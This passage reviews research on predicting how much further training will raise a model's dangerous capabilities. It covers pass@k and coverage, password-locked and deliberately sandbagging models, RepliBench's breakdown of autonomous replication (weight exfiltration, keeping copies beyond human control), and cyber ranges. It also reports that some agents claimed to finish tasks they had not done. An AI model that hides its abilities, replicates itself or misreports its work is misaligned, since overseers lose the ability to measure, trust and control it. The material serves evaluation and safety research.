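This took a lot of RL. In Zhang and Liu's own training runs, which held out 20 types of object, the model hardly improved on previously unsolved prompts after 26,000 sampled images. After 44,000 to 78,000 images sampled in training on spatial relations, it began to solve such prompts, first with objects it had practised and then, more slowly, with objects it hadn't. If language models behave similarly, a small trial run of RL could show little gain even when the full run would produce a large one.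 But image models explore differently from language models. Their randomness comes from noise, and RL cannot change the amount of noise, whereas it can make a language model's answers more or less varied.

### Coverage

Theoretical work helps explain why pass@k usually predicts the gain from reinforcement learning better than loss does. *The Coverage Principle* (Fan Chen, Audrey Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies coverage, which measures whether a pretrained model gives good answers enough probability for later methods to find them. The simplest such method is best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the best one. The paper shows that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work. The principle in its title is that training a model to predict the next token tends to produce good coverage, even though this training doesn't directly optimize coverage.

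They describe a model by its coverage profile. Let p*(y|x) be the probability of answer y to prompt x in the data that the model should imitate, and let p₀(y|x) be the model's own probability of that answer. The profile is

Cov(N) = P( p*(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ≥ N )

where the prompt and answer come from the data. It gives the share of answers that the model makes at least N times too rare. A low value is good, and the value falls as N grows, because more attempts can make up for lower probabilities.

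Two models with the same loss can have very different profiles. Suppose the data contain only correct answers. Model A gives every answer a probability about 7.4 times too low. Model B gives exactly the right probabilities on 90% of prompts, but on the other 10% its probabilities are about 485 million times too low. The logarithm of the ratio averages 2 for both models, since ln 7.4 is about 2 and so is a tenth of ln 485,000,000, so they have the same loss per answer. At N = 1,000, however, Cov is 0 for model A and 10% for model B. With a thousand attempts per prompt, RL would have successes to reinforce on every prompt for model A, but for model B it would probably find none on a tenth of the prompts, unless there are correct answers that the data don't contain.

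Another disadvantage of loss is that it adds up errors over every token, so an answer's total error tends to grow with its length, even if most of the errors concern wording. Fan Chen and colleagues prove that, as the amount of training data increases, coverage can improve faster than loss and without the same dependence on length. A model may therefore become ready for RL before its loss shows it. Chen and colleagues also use coverage to choose between saved copies of a model.

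An evaluator can't calculate the profile for a dangerous task, because nobody knows the true probabilities of all good answers. The probability of one expert solution isn't an adequate substitute. If a model gives each of the solution's 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.9, it gives the whole text a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, but it might still often solve the task in other words. Sampling counts any correct answer, so pass@k is a practical estimate of coverage, though it can't detect success rates far below 1/k.

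The theory describes a model at one moment, but coverage can change during RL. The image model had poor coverage of 31 prompts when training began, but RL on related prompts improved its coverage of them. In the puzzle experiment by Prakash and Buvanesh, success on easier puzzles allowed the model to learn harder ones. Poor coverage of a dangerous task is therefore reassuring only if the developer's RL excludes easier or related tasks that the model can sometimes complete.

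### Reasoning habits

Models with similar scores can gain very different amounts from the same RL. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, on the number puzzle Countdown. Both started with low scores, but after identical RL, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

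Gandhi and colleagues looked for the cause by counting four reasoning habits in the models before RL: checking a result, going back after a failed attempt, setting an intermediate goal, and working backwards from the target. Qwen already showed some of these habits, especially checking and going back, while Llama rarely did.

They then tested whether the habits caused the difference. When they fine-tuned Llama on examples of the habits before RL, it improved at least as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as examples with right ones if they showed the same habits, so it is unlikely that Llama had just learned the answers or better arithmetic. Llama also matched Qwen's progress after further pretraining on mathematical text that the researchers had selected and rewritten to contain more of the habits.

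This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the habits and saw the effect on RL. The habits also fit the account of chaining in the earlier experiments. A model that checks its intermediate results and goes back after an error has more chances to complete a long chain, which gives RL more successes to reinforce. Unlike component scores, the habits concern how a model handles the whole task.

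An evaluator could count the habits in a base model's attempts at a dangerous task, even if every attempt fails. But the experiment used two small models and one puzzle in which trying several combinations is an obvious strategy. Almost all newer base models may also show the habits, since developers such as the Olmo team now include written reasoning in mid-training. If so, counting the habits would no longer help predict which models will gain most. Finding none wouldn't be very reassuring either, because Gandhi and colleagues could add them with a small amount of fine-tuning.

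### Recognizing good answers

A discrimination test measures whether a model can distinguish a good answer from a flawed one. RuDE, a method from May 2026, uses discrimination to assess base models. The test doesn't require the model to produce a correct answer, so it can give different results for two models that both fail every attempt at the task. The evaluator can also make the flawed answer differ from the good one in a single step, such as an action taken too early, to test whether the model recognizes the correct order.

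However, a model may recognize a correct plan without being able to generate one, and RL cannot reinforce a plan the model never generates. The model may also choose the better answer for superficial reasons, such as its length or style. Discrimination is therefore more useful as a sign of relevant knowledge than as a forecast of what RL will achieve.

### Choosing between the measurements

For tasks that a base model sometimes completes, pass@k has the most direct support. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, it predicted results after RL better than ordinary scores did. It also tracked results after RL in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, and the theory of coverage gives a reason for both findings. For tasks that the model never completes, success on related tasks and scores on component skills can still distinguish between models. In Qu's experiment, when training included some worked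 examples, only component scores separated the models that later learned the chains from those that didn't.

None of these experiments used dangerous tasks, and most used models far smaller than the leading ones. Discrimination tests, like component tests, may overestimate a model's capabilities, while pass@k on a single task may underestimate them.

| Measurement | What it measures | Main support | Main weakness |
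|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Average accuracy in predicting unseen text | Forecasts general strength after pretraining (Kaplan) | Models with nearly equal loss scored from 127 to 149 |
| Score after SFT | Accuracy shortly before RL | Easy to obtain | Easy or uniform training examples can inflate it (Kang and colleagues) |
| Loss on unseen worked solutions | How well a model predicts good solutions to similar problems | Predicted results after RL better than scores did (Kang and colleagues) | Needs expert solutions; tested only in mathematics |
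| Pass@k on the task | Whether RL would have successes to reinforce | Tracked pass@k after RL (*RL Excursions during Pre-Training*) | Zero successes can precede a large gain |
| Pass@k on related tasks | Whether the model sometimes succeeds at the same kind of task | 16% on spatial relations rose to 94%, including on unsolved prompts (Zhang and Liu) | Works only if the tasks fail for a shared reason |
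| Component scores and handoff curve | Which steps a model can do, and where it gets stuck | Separated models that all scored zero on the whole task (Qu) | High scores do not ensure that RL will teach the chain |
| Reasoning habits | Checking, going back, setting goals, working backwards | Adding the habits increased the gain from RL (Gandhi and colleagues) | Two small models and one puzzle; fine-tuning can add them later |
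| Discrimination | Whether a model can distinguish good answers from flawed ones | Can separate models that fail every attempt | Recognizing an answer may be easier than producing one |

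## How much capability do evaluations miss before further training?

Evaluations can miss a large part of what a model will do after further training, and nobody has a reliable way to forecast how much. On one science benchmark, the training that turned OpenAI's GPT-4o into the reasoning model o1 raised the score about as much as nine times more pretraining compute would have. OpenAI also took a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning and trained it further in two dangerous domains, biology and hacking. The model improved substantially in biology but hardly at all in hacking.

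### Five sources of the gap

The elicitation gap, or the shortfall between a measured score and what better elicitation would bring out, can arise in five ways:

1. The prompt is poor. A base model that gets no solved examples, for instance, may seem to lack skills that it has.
2. The model lacks tools, or the software that connects it to them is poor. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% on programming tasks with a plain command line and 52.1% with OpenAI's own coding software.
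3. The evaluator allows too few attempts or cuts answers off too early.
4. The model withholds effort, which researchers call sandbagging.
5. The ability doesn't exist yet, and only more training would create it.

Component tests address only abilities that a model doesn't have yet. Evaluators can find abilities it already has through better prompts, better software, more attempts and tests for sandbagging, and they should try these before interpreting component scores. A poor prompt lowers scores on both the separate steps and the whole task. Poor software can make a model fail the whole task even if it could combine the steps, and an evaluator might then wrongly conclude that the model needs RL to combine them.

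These ordinary causes can have a large effect. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the evaluator METR found that on some agent tasks, changing the elicitation method made much more difference than changing the model version. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's evaluation as a lower bound on the model's capability, because someone else may get more from the same model with different prompts, software or fine-tuning budget.

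Strictly speaking, an ability that appears only after a long RL run belongs to a new model, so it counts as capability uplift rather than part of the original model's elicitation gap. In practice the two are hard to separate, because evaluators also use fine-tuning to bring out abilities a model already has.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put improvements of many kinds on one scale. They reviewed "post-training enhancements", a broad term that covers prompting, tools, software for agents, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. The calculation has four steps:

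1. Measure the performance p of a plain model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the performance p* of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute needed to train a plain model that reaches p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer, for example, is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Training took about 1.5 × 10²² operations for Toolformer and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, roughly 20 times as many, so the gain on these tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, although it had a translation tool.

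When no larger model is available for a direct comparison, Davidson and colleagues assume that performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. In one mathematics study, a model with about 200 times more compute scored 20 percentage points higher. A better way of training the program that chose among the model's answers added 8 points, a gain equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times more compute. This assumption can give absurd results. It implies that fine-tuning Minerva on scientific papers and taking a majority vote among its answers was equivalent to using 1.2 million times more compute on one benchmark. Davidson and colleagues doubt their highest estimates of this kind.

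Most of the surveyed enhancements gave a gain above 5 on at least some benchmarks, and a few gains exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. Some enhancements needed no extra compute to run the model, while others multiplied it by about 100 or more. The gains may be overstated, because researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their methods do best. A large gain can also occur simply because more training compute hardly improves scores on a particular benchmark.

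The measure has two more serious drawbacks for the proposal to test component skills. It combines several sources of the elicitation gap, since a better prompt and a new round of training both count as enhancements. It also can't give a meaningful comparison where a warning would be most useful, such as on a long dangerous task that every base model fails. Davidson and colleagues point out that if no plain model can do a task at all, no amount of extra compute makes the comparison meaningful.

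They recommend that evaluators use the best available enhancements, treat the result as a lower bound, and add a safety buffer so that protections take effect before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts.

A buffer based on end-to-end scores can fail for long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and joining them adds no difficulty. A model that succeeds at each step 60% of the time completes the whole task only 0.6% of the time, far below a 10% threshold. If further training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the task 60% of the time. A component test before that training would have shown that the model already succeeded at each step more than half the time.

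The right buffer size depends on how fast enhancements improve. In work for SaferAI, which assesses the risks of AI models, Eli and Joel extended the survey to estimate a trend over time. They got only very rough figures and concluded that the data were insufficient. They called for experiments on how enhancements combine, and for direct tests on benchmarks relevant to dangerous abilities. Davidson and colleagues likewise suspected that combining enhancements brings diminishing returns but lacked the data to check.

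### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI introduced o1 less than a year after the survey by Davidson and colleagues, and Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the survey's measure to it. The analysis fitted a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's earlier models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On difficult science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Estimates for other tests and models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The extra training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

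A tenfold gain is no larger than many in the 2023 survey, but this one applied much more widely. Teaching a model to use a calculator helps with arithmetic, whereas reasoning models improved on about 90% of the benchmarks Epoch AI compared, usually by more than 5 percentage points. A buffer based on the typical size of earlier gains might have been large enough on any one test, but an evaluator who expected each gain to stay within a narrow domain would have been wrong.

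For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI attributes about half of the gain to reasoning training and half to letting the model think for longer. Since the two effects multiply, a tenfold gain would split into two factors of about 3.2. The estimates are very uncertain, partly because outsiders have to guess which base model each reasoning model came from.

General capability also began improving faster at about this time. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models' scores on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on RL, though we can't tell from the timing alone how much of the acceleration RL caused.

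### Recovering an ability that researchers hid

To test an elicitation method, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

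A natural measure of success is the share of the hidden performance that comes back:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a locked model scores 20%, rises to 60% with the password and reaches 58% after fine-tuning, recovery is 38/40, or 95%.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested models on programming, mathematics, finding errors in code, and multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations recovered little more than four did. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer contains little information. Demonstrations from one subject usually recovered performance in others too, even when each subject had its own password.

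When the demonstrations came from a weaker model and were often wrong, the locked model outperformed the weaker model but often stayed well below its own true ability, however many demonstrations it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The method was also unreliable when the demonstrations were hard for the model to imitate or came from a subject in which it had never hidden its ability.

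The researchers then removed the demonstrations and gave the models only a score for each answer. One method had the model generate 640 answers, fine-tuned it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in finding errors, provided that the locked model's answers were good enough to begin with. Recovery was much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and so rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. A model locked to produce random text did not recover. RL therefore needed occasional successes even to recover an ability the model already had.

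In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the test harder by asking investigators to find out which models were hiding abilities. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, including two that did. Both had 70 billion parameters but imitated an 8-billion-parameter version unless a trigger was present. For one of them, the trigger was a list of available tools indented by two spaces instead of four.

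The hidden abilities were hard to notice because the models made ordinary mistakes. One question listed furniture and musical instruments, including five trombones, and asked how many instruments there were. With its trigger present, the model counted 11. Without it, the model listed eight items and answered 8, counting the trombones as one and including the chairs even though it had noted that they were not an instrument.

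After 160 hours of reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the investigators had classified only one of the five models correctly. They judged one of the two sandbagging models to be the only model fit for deployment. After a further 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they had classified two of the five correctly. Later analysis showed that fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the relevant task restored full performance in both sandbagging models. Demonstrations of other tasks did not restore it, nor did training the models to stop refusing requests.

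Fine-tuning sometimes improved the honest models too, which confused the investigators trying to decide whether each model was hiding something. This matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, because the higher score is real in either case.

More recent methods change a model's internal activity directly. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports recovery of 94% to 101% on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, about the same as fine-tuning. The method also worked on a model with no password that had learned to underperform through RL. It is unknown whether it would work on sandbagging that nobody deliberately created. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) presents another such method, but describes fine-tuning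 as the most widely used approach.

### Abilities a model has not yet learned

Success at recovering hidden abilities is weak evidence about the abilities RL might create. A password-locked model can already do the task, so elicitation only has to change which of two behaviours it shows. If a single demonstration is enough to restore good performance on thousands of programming problems, the model must already have had the knowledge to solve them, because one demonstration can't contain it all.

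A base model that has every component skill but can't chain them has no complete behaviour to restore. In Qu's experiment, RL taught only one of three such models to chain its skills. A few demonstrations might also have failed to teach the other two, despite their near-perfect component scores.

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a base model on a few good demonstrations of a dangerous task, and the model's score stays near zero. That would be fairly good evidence that the model isn't hiding the ability, at least if it can imitate the demonstrations. The model might still learn the ability from thousands of further examples or a long RL run. Greenblatt and colleagues make the same distinction. They use locked models to test whether a method finds abilities that some prompt could already bring out, and they warn that other fine-tuning and tools may add new abilities.

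Rapid improvement also can't show by itself whether a model already had an ability. Lake and Baroni's network had no hidden ability to follow new "jump" commands, but it learned to follow most of them from 32 examples. The number of examples a model needs therefore measures how close it was to having the ability.

The locked models may also be unusually easy to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues trained them to do the task well with the password, which probably made good performance easier to restore. In a small experiment with simple functions, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards by fine-tuning. Taylor and colleagues add that a model that underperforms for its own reasons might resist elicitation in ways their models did not.

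### Forecasts with weak and strong elicitation

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) estimated how well future agents would do on three benchmarks, both with a simple set-up and with the best available one. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified (500 real software problems), Cybench (professional hacking challenges) and RE-Bench (research engineering in machine learning).

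The agent set-up made a large difference even for one model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple agent that had a command line, Python and a file editor, while the best public agent using a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model solved 62.2%.

The forecast had two stages. The first predicted a model's rating z from its release date t, using ratings from a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The second turned the rating into a benchmark score:

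z = a·t + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(c·z + d))

Pimpale and colleagues fitted the constants a, b, c and d to earlier models. The first formula is a straight line, and the second is an S-shaped curve that levels off near 0 and 1. When they tested the method on past data, its typical error for the best models was about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from the release date.

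Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025, which allow a check:

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple agent | Forecast for January 2026, best agents | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.13, on five of seven tasks |

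The forecast for the best agents was slightly too high on SWE-bench Verified and much too low on Cybench. Models passed the expert level on RE-Bench about a year before the forecast date of December 2026, though they may have used a better set-up than the simple one the forecast was based on.

The forecast for simple agents was much too low on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench website also reports results for models using a minimal agent that has only a command line. The programmer Willison reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with this agent, 23 points above the forecast for January. The forecast had simple agents reaching 90% in January 2028, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) shows Claude Opus 5 at 97% with the same kind of agent by September 2026.

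Pimpale and colleagues expected a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate agents, but by early 2026 it was about 4. Developers had probably trained models to do much of what elaborate software used to do for them, such as planning a repair and testing it. If so, testing an older model with the best software would have only partly shown what training would add. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of RL, because the newer models also had different pretraining.

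Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a summary of the same work, warned that reinforcement learning on agent tasks could make even the forecast for the best agents too low. Human forecasters made some of the same mistakes. Epoch AI reports that the median of 421 respondents expected a score of 62% on Cybench. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which it did.

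### Running the training and measuring the result

A developer can run further training rather than forecast what it would add. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used the company's most effective RL methods to make the larger version as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and perhaps several million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

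The model's scores rose substantially on many biology tests. Much of the rise came from the model no longer refusing to answer and from better use of web search, so it wasn't all new ability. On one set of questions about biological threats, the model went from scoring zero to outscoring human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Across four outside tests, it did about as well as o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold.

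The score on professional-level hacking challenges rose by less than the margin of error. Other methods, including supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successes, added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them at least once.

In the hacking study, the researchers trained the model on individual challenges and then tested it on simulated networks, where it had to chain many actions together. Without hints, neither the model nor o3 succeeded on any of the networks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches. This resembles the earlier finding that practicing skills separately does little to help with a task that requires combining them, although many of the individual challenges also take several steps.

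OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either domain, even after this training. This finding contributed to the decision to release the model.

Such a test gives more direct evidence than a component score or a forecast, because it measures what a model can do after training. But the result applies only to the training the developer tried. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited, that their agent software was simple, and that further pretraining on the biological material they had filtered out might have made the model more capable. A more skilled attacker, or the same one using better methods a year later, could get more capability out of the model than the developer did.

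The small gains in hacking also don't show that RL adds little to a base model, because OpenAI began with a model that had already gone through extensive RL on a wide range of tasks. The researchers expected only targeted improvements from more RL. To measure the full effect of RL in the same way, a developer would have to start from the base model and carry out most of its post-training. The model with the new abilities would then already exist, so the developer could use the test to help decide whether to release it, but not as a warning before RL.

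## How do current dangerous-capability tests use component tasks?

Evaluators usually divide dangerous tasks into parts to grade finished models, not to forecast what further training will add. In hacking, models' scores on separate skills have roughly tracked how far they get through a simulated attack. However, extrapolating from trends in those scores underestimated the next models.

### Autonomous replication in parts

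The fullest example is *RepliBench*, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025. It measures the skills an AI agent would need for autonomous replication, which means copying itself across the internet without human help. The researchers adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to work backwards from an accident to the events that could cause it. This gave them four domains: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), obtaining money or computing power, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running without humans regaining control. They divided these domains into 20 task families containing 86 tasks.

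*RepliBench* tested five leading models in a closed environment, using simulated versions of outside services where possible. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest variants. According to the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* announcement, models did well on tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as renting computers from a cloud provider, but failed completely at the identity checks that control access to financial services. They also struggled to set up durable copies from scratch and to extract model weights protected by realistic defences.

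Pass@10 is a generous measure of success at a single step. A model that succeeds on 7% of tries has a pass@10 of about 52%. If replication required four such steps and allowed one try at each, the model would complete it about once in 40,000 attempts. Ten tries may be realistic for some steps, but not for those where a failure would alert someone.

According to the Institute, a model that can't perform all the parts probably can't replicate, but success on every part would not guarantee that it could. Developers can therefore use failures on the parts to argue that a model is safe because it can't replicate.

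That argument holds only if the model can't get around the part it fails. A model that can't pass an identity check might get a person to open the account, and Black and colleagues acknowledge that human help could make up for missing skills. The argument also requires that the model tried. Some models reported finishing tasks without doing anything, and some recognized that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. Others skipped subtasks that seemed ethically dubious, or stopped early despite instructions not to.

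To conclude that a model *could* replicate, an evaluator would need to know that the list of components is complete and that the model can combine them. A few *RepliBench* tasks combine several skills, such as making a copy that can copy itself, but none tests the whole process. The Institute named end-to-end tests in realistic security environments as future work.

Scores on the component tasks rose quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. Models were still best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at setting up copies and keeping them running. Qu scores a model by its weakest step because an average can hide a weakness like this.

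The Institute found a similar gap between component skills and the full task in a computer-based biological design task. Models had become better at finding the pieces of the design in online databases, but they still struggled to complete the design, for example because they put the pieces together in the wrong order.

### Estimating the chance of full success

Google DeepMind's 2024 evaluations, by Mary Phuong and colleagues, used component tasks to estimate how often an agent would complete a task that it rarely or never completed in testing. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, explain the method. Evaluators choose milestones that the agent must pass in a fixed order. For each one, they start the agent as if it had already passed all the earlier ones, using a solution that a person wrote. They then multiply the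 success rates:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of passing the second milestone once the agent has passed the first.

Testing each milestone separately takes far fewer runs than testing the whole task. An agent that passes each of four milestones 10% of the time completes the task once in 10,000 attempts on average, but 100 runs at each milestone would produce about ten successes at each. Runs that begin partway through the task also test whether the agent can continue from an earlier result, which tests of isolated skills do not.

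Højmark and colleagues compared such estimates with actual success rates on ten tasks that involved running code and solving logic and mathematics problems. They ran each task 100 times from the start and 100 times from each milestone, using starting points that the agent had reached itself. When a run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the estimates were accurate for all but one task. When any correct final answer counted as a success, the estimates were consistently too low, and for seven of the ten tasks the actual rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval.

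The agents had reached correct answers without following the milestones, even though the researchers had chosen tasks in which each step depended on the last. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in complex tasks such as repairing a large program, where an agent can often choose what to do first. A prepared start can also cause the opposite error, because an agent that gets halfway through a task by itself may leave faulty files behind, while the human-written solution gives it a clean start.

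If an agent fails a milestone every time, DeepMind's method uses human help. At each step, the model proposes several actions, ranked from most to least probable, and an expert picks the first useful one. If that action is number i on the list, the evaluators multiply the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)), which halves the estimate even when the expert picks the top action. An agent that needed no help over ten steps would therefore get an estimated success rate of only about 1 in 1,000. Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated success on every task, and by more than milestone scoring did.

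Like the product rule, milestone scoring underestimates success on the whole task when failures tend to occur together. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose attempts all succeed or all fail for some shared reason. If they succeed 10% of the time, multiplying the success rates at two milestones predicts that the agent will complete the whole task 1% of the time, but it does so 10% of the time.

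Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also ask what failing every run shows about an agent that can keep trying. On one of DeepMind's tasks, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. The evaluators concluded that the chance of completing the task in a single trial was below one in 2,700.

The risk from repeated attempts depends on how much progress each failure erases. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing each of four milestones and can make 100 attempts, each at one milestone. Its chance of finishing is about one in a million if every failure sends it back to the start, and about 2% if it keeps its progress.

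For the Gemini record, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. It could make 185 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. A dangerous task could involve both kinds of failure, since an agent may keep an account it has opened but lose all its progress if someone notices what it is doing. The calculation assumes that there is no other route to finishing the task, that the agent doesn't improve between attempts, and that success from the prepared starts is at least as likely as success in real use.

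Google DeepMind's later report on a newer model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), compares the model's results with capability thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no threshold in the four areas tested, but its ability to help with cyberattacks had risen enough that the company planned more frequent tests and faster work on protections. DeepMind treated partial capability as a warning about what may follow, much as the proposal to test component skills would, but it tested a model it had already trained.

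### How far an agent gets along a chain

The AI Security Institute tests hacking with narrow tasks and cyber ranges. Each narrow task requires specific skills, such as finding a weakness in a program. A cyber range is a simulated company network in which an agent has to chain many actions. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the Institute estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network, and the evaluators count how many steps it completes using up to 100 million tokens.

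The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026. The model finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Progress continued up to the token limit, so a larger token budget would probably have produced higher scores.

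The average number of steps completed isn't enough to determine how often an agent finishes the whole task. An average of 16 out of 32 could come from an agent that always stops halfway, or from one that finishes half its runs and completes no steps in the rest.

In a range, each step depends on the agent's earlier steps, so the score reflects dependence that separate tests miss. But the agent never reaches the steps after the one where it gets stuck. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computing parts of the network, so the Institute warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. For an earlier range with nine stages, the Institute reported results on the first three stages in isolation. Testing stages in isolation measures later skills even if the agent would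 normally fail before reaching them, but it leaves out the effects of the agent's earlier mistakes.

Both 2026 ranges contain chains of weaknesses that their designers planted. Zero Energy, the newest and hardest range, has stronger security and no planted route. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, using routes the designers had not planned, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the Institute had turned off the models' safeguards, that no security team was watching the simulated network, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

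When a test has no planted route, any successful attack counts, which avoids the bias that Højmark and colleagues found in milestone scoring. But evaluators can't list the necessary steps in advance, so partial progress is harder to score.

| Design | Dependence between steps | Alternative routes | Missing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RepliBench* | Mostly untested, because agents attempt the tasks separately | Could make failure on a part falsely reassuring | Could make success on every part falsely alarming |
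| Milestone scoring | Partly tested, through starts partway along the task | Make the estimate too low | Few, because each run must cover everything up to the next milestone |
| The Last Ones | Tested, but only up to the point where the agent gets stuck | Limited, because the designers planned the chain | Active defenders and security alerts |
| Zero Energy | Tested | Count as success | Active defenders |

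### Have component scores foretold success on the whole task?

*RepliBench* can't show whether component scores predict autonomous replication, because it has no end-to-end score to compare them with. Højmark and colleagues checked milestone estimates against the same model's success rate, not a later model's. The cyber tests are more informative because the Institute has run both narrow tasks and cyber ranges on successive models.

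Models began to succeed at expert-level narrow tasks in 2025, and a model first completed The Last Ones in April 2026. That order alone is weak evidence that component tests predict later capabilities, because a model can hardly complete an attack without the skills it requires. A useful forecast would also have to identify which models would succeed and when.

Scores on narrow tasks have been a fair guide to which models would complete a full attack. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% on the harder narrow tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, with GPT-5.5 slightly higher. GPT-5.4 completed The Last Ones in none of its ten attempts, while Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each completed it in three of ten. The first complete attacks thus accompanied a moderate rise in component scores, as expected from the product rule for a long chain. Ten attempts per model are too few to measure the difference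 precisely.

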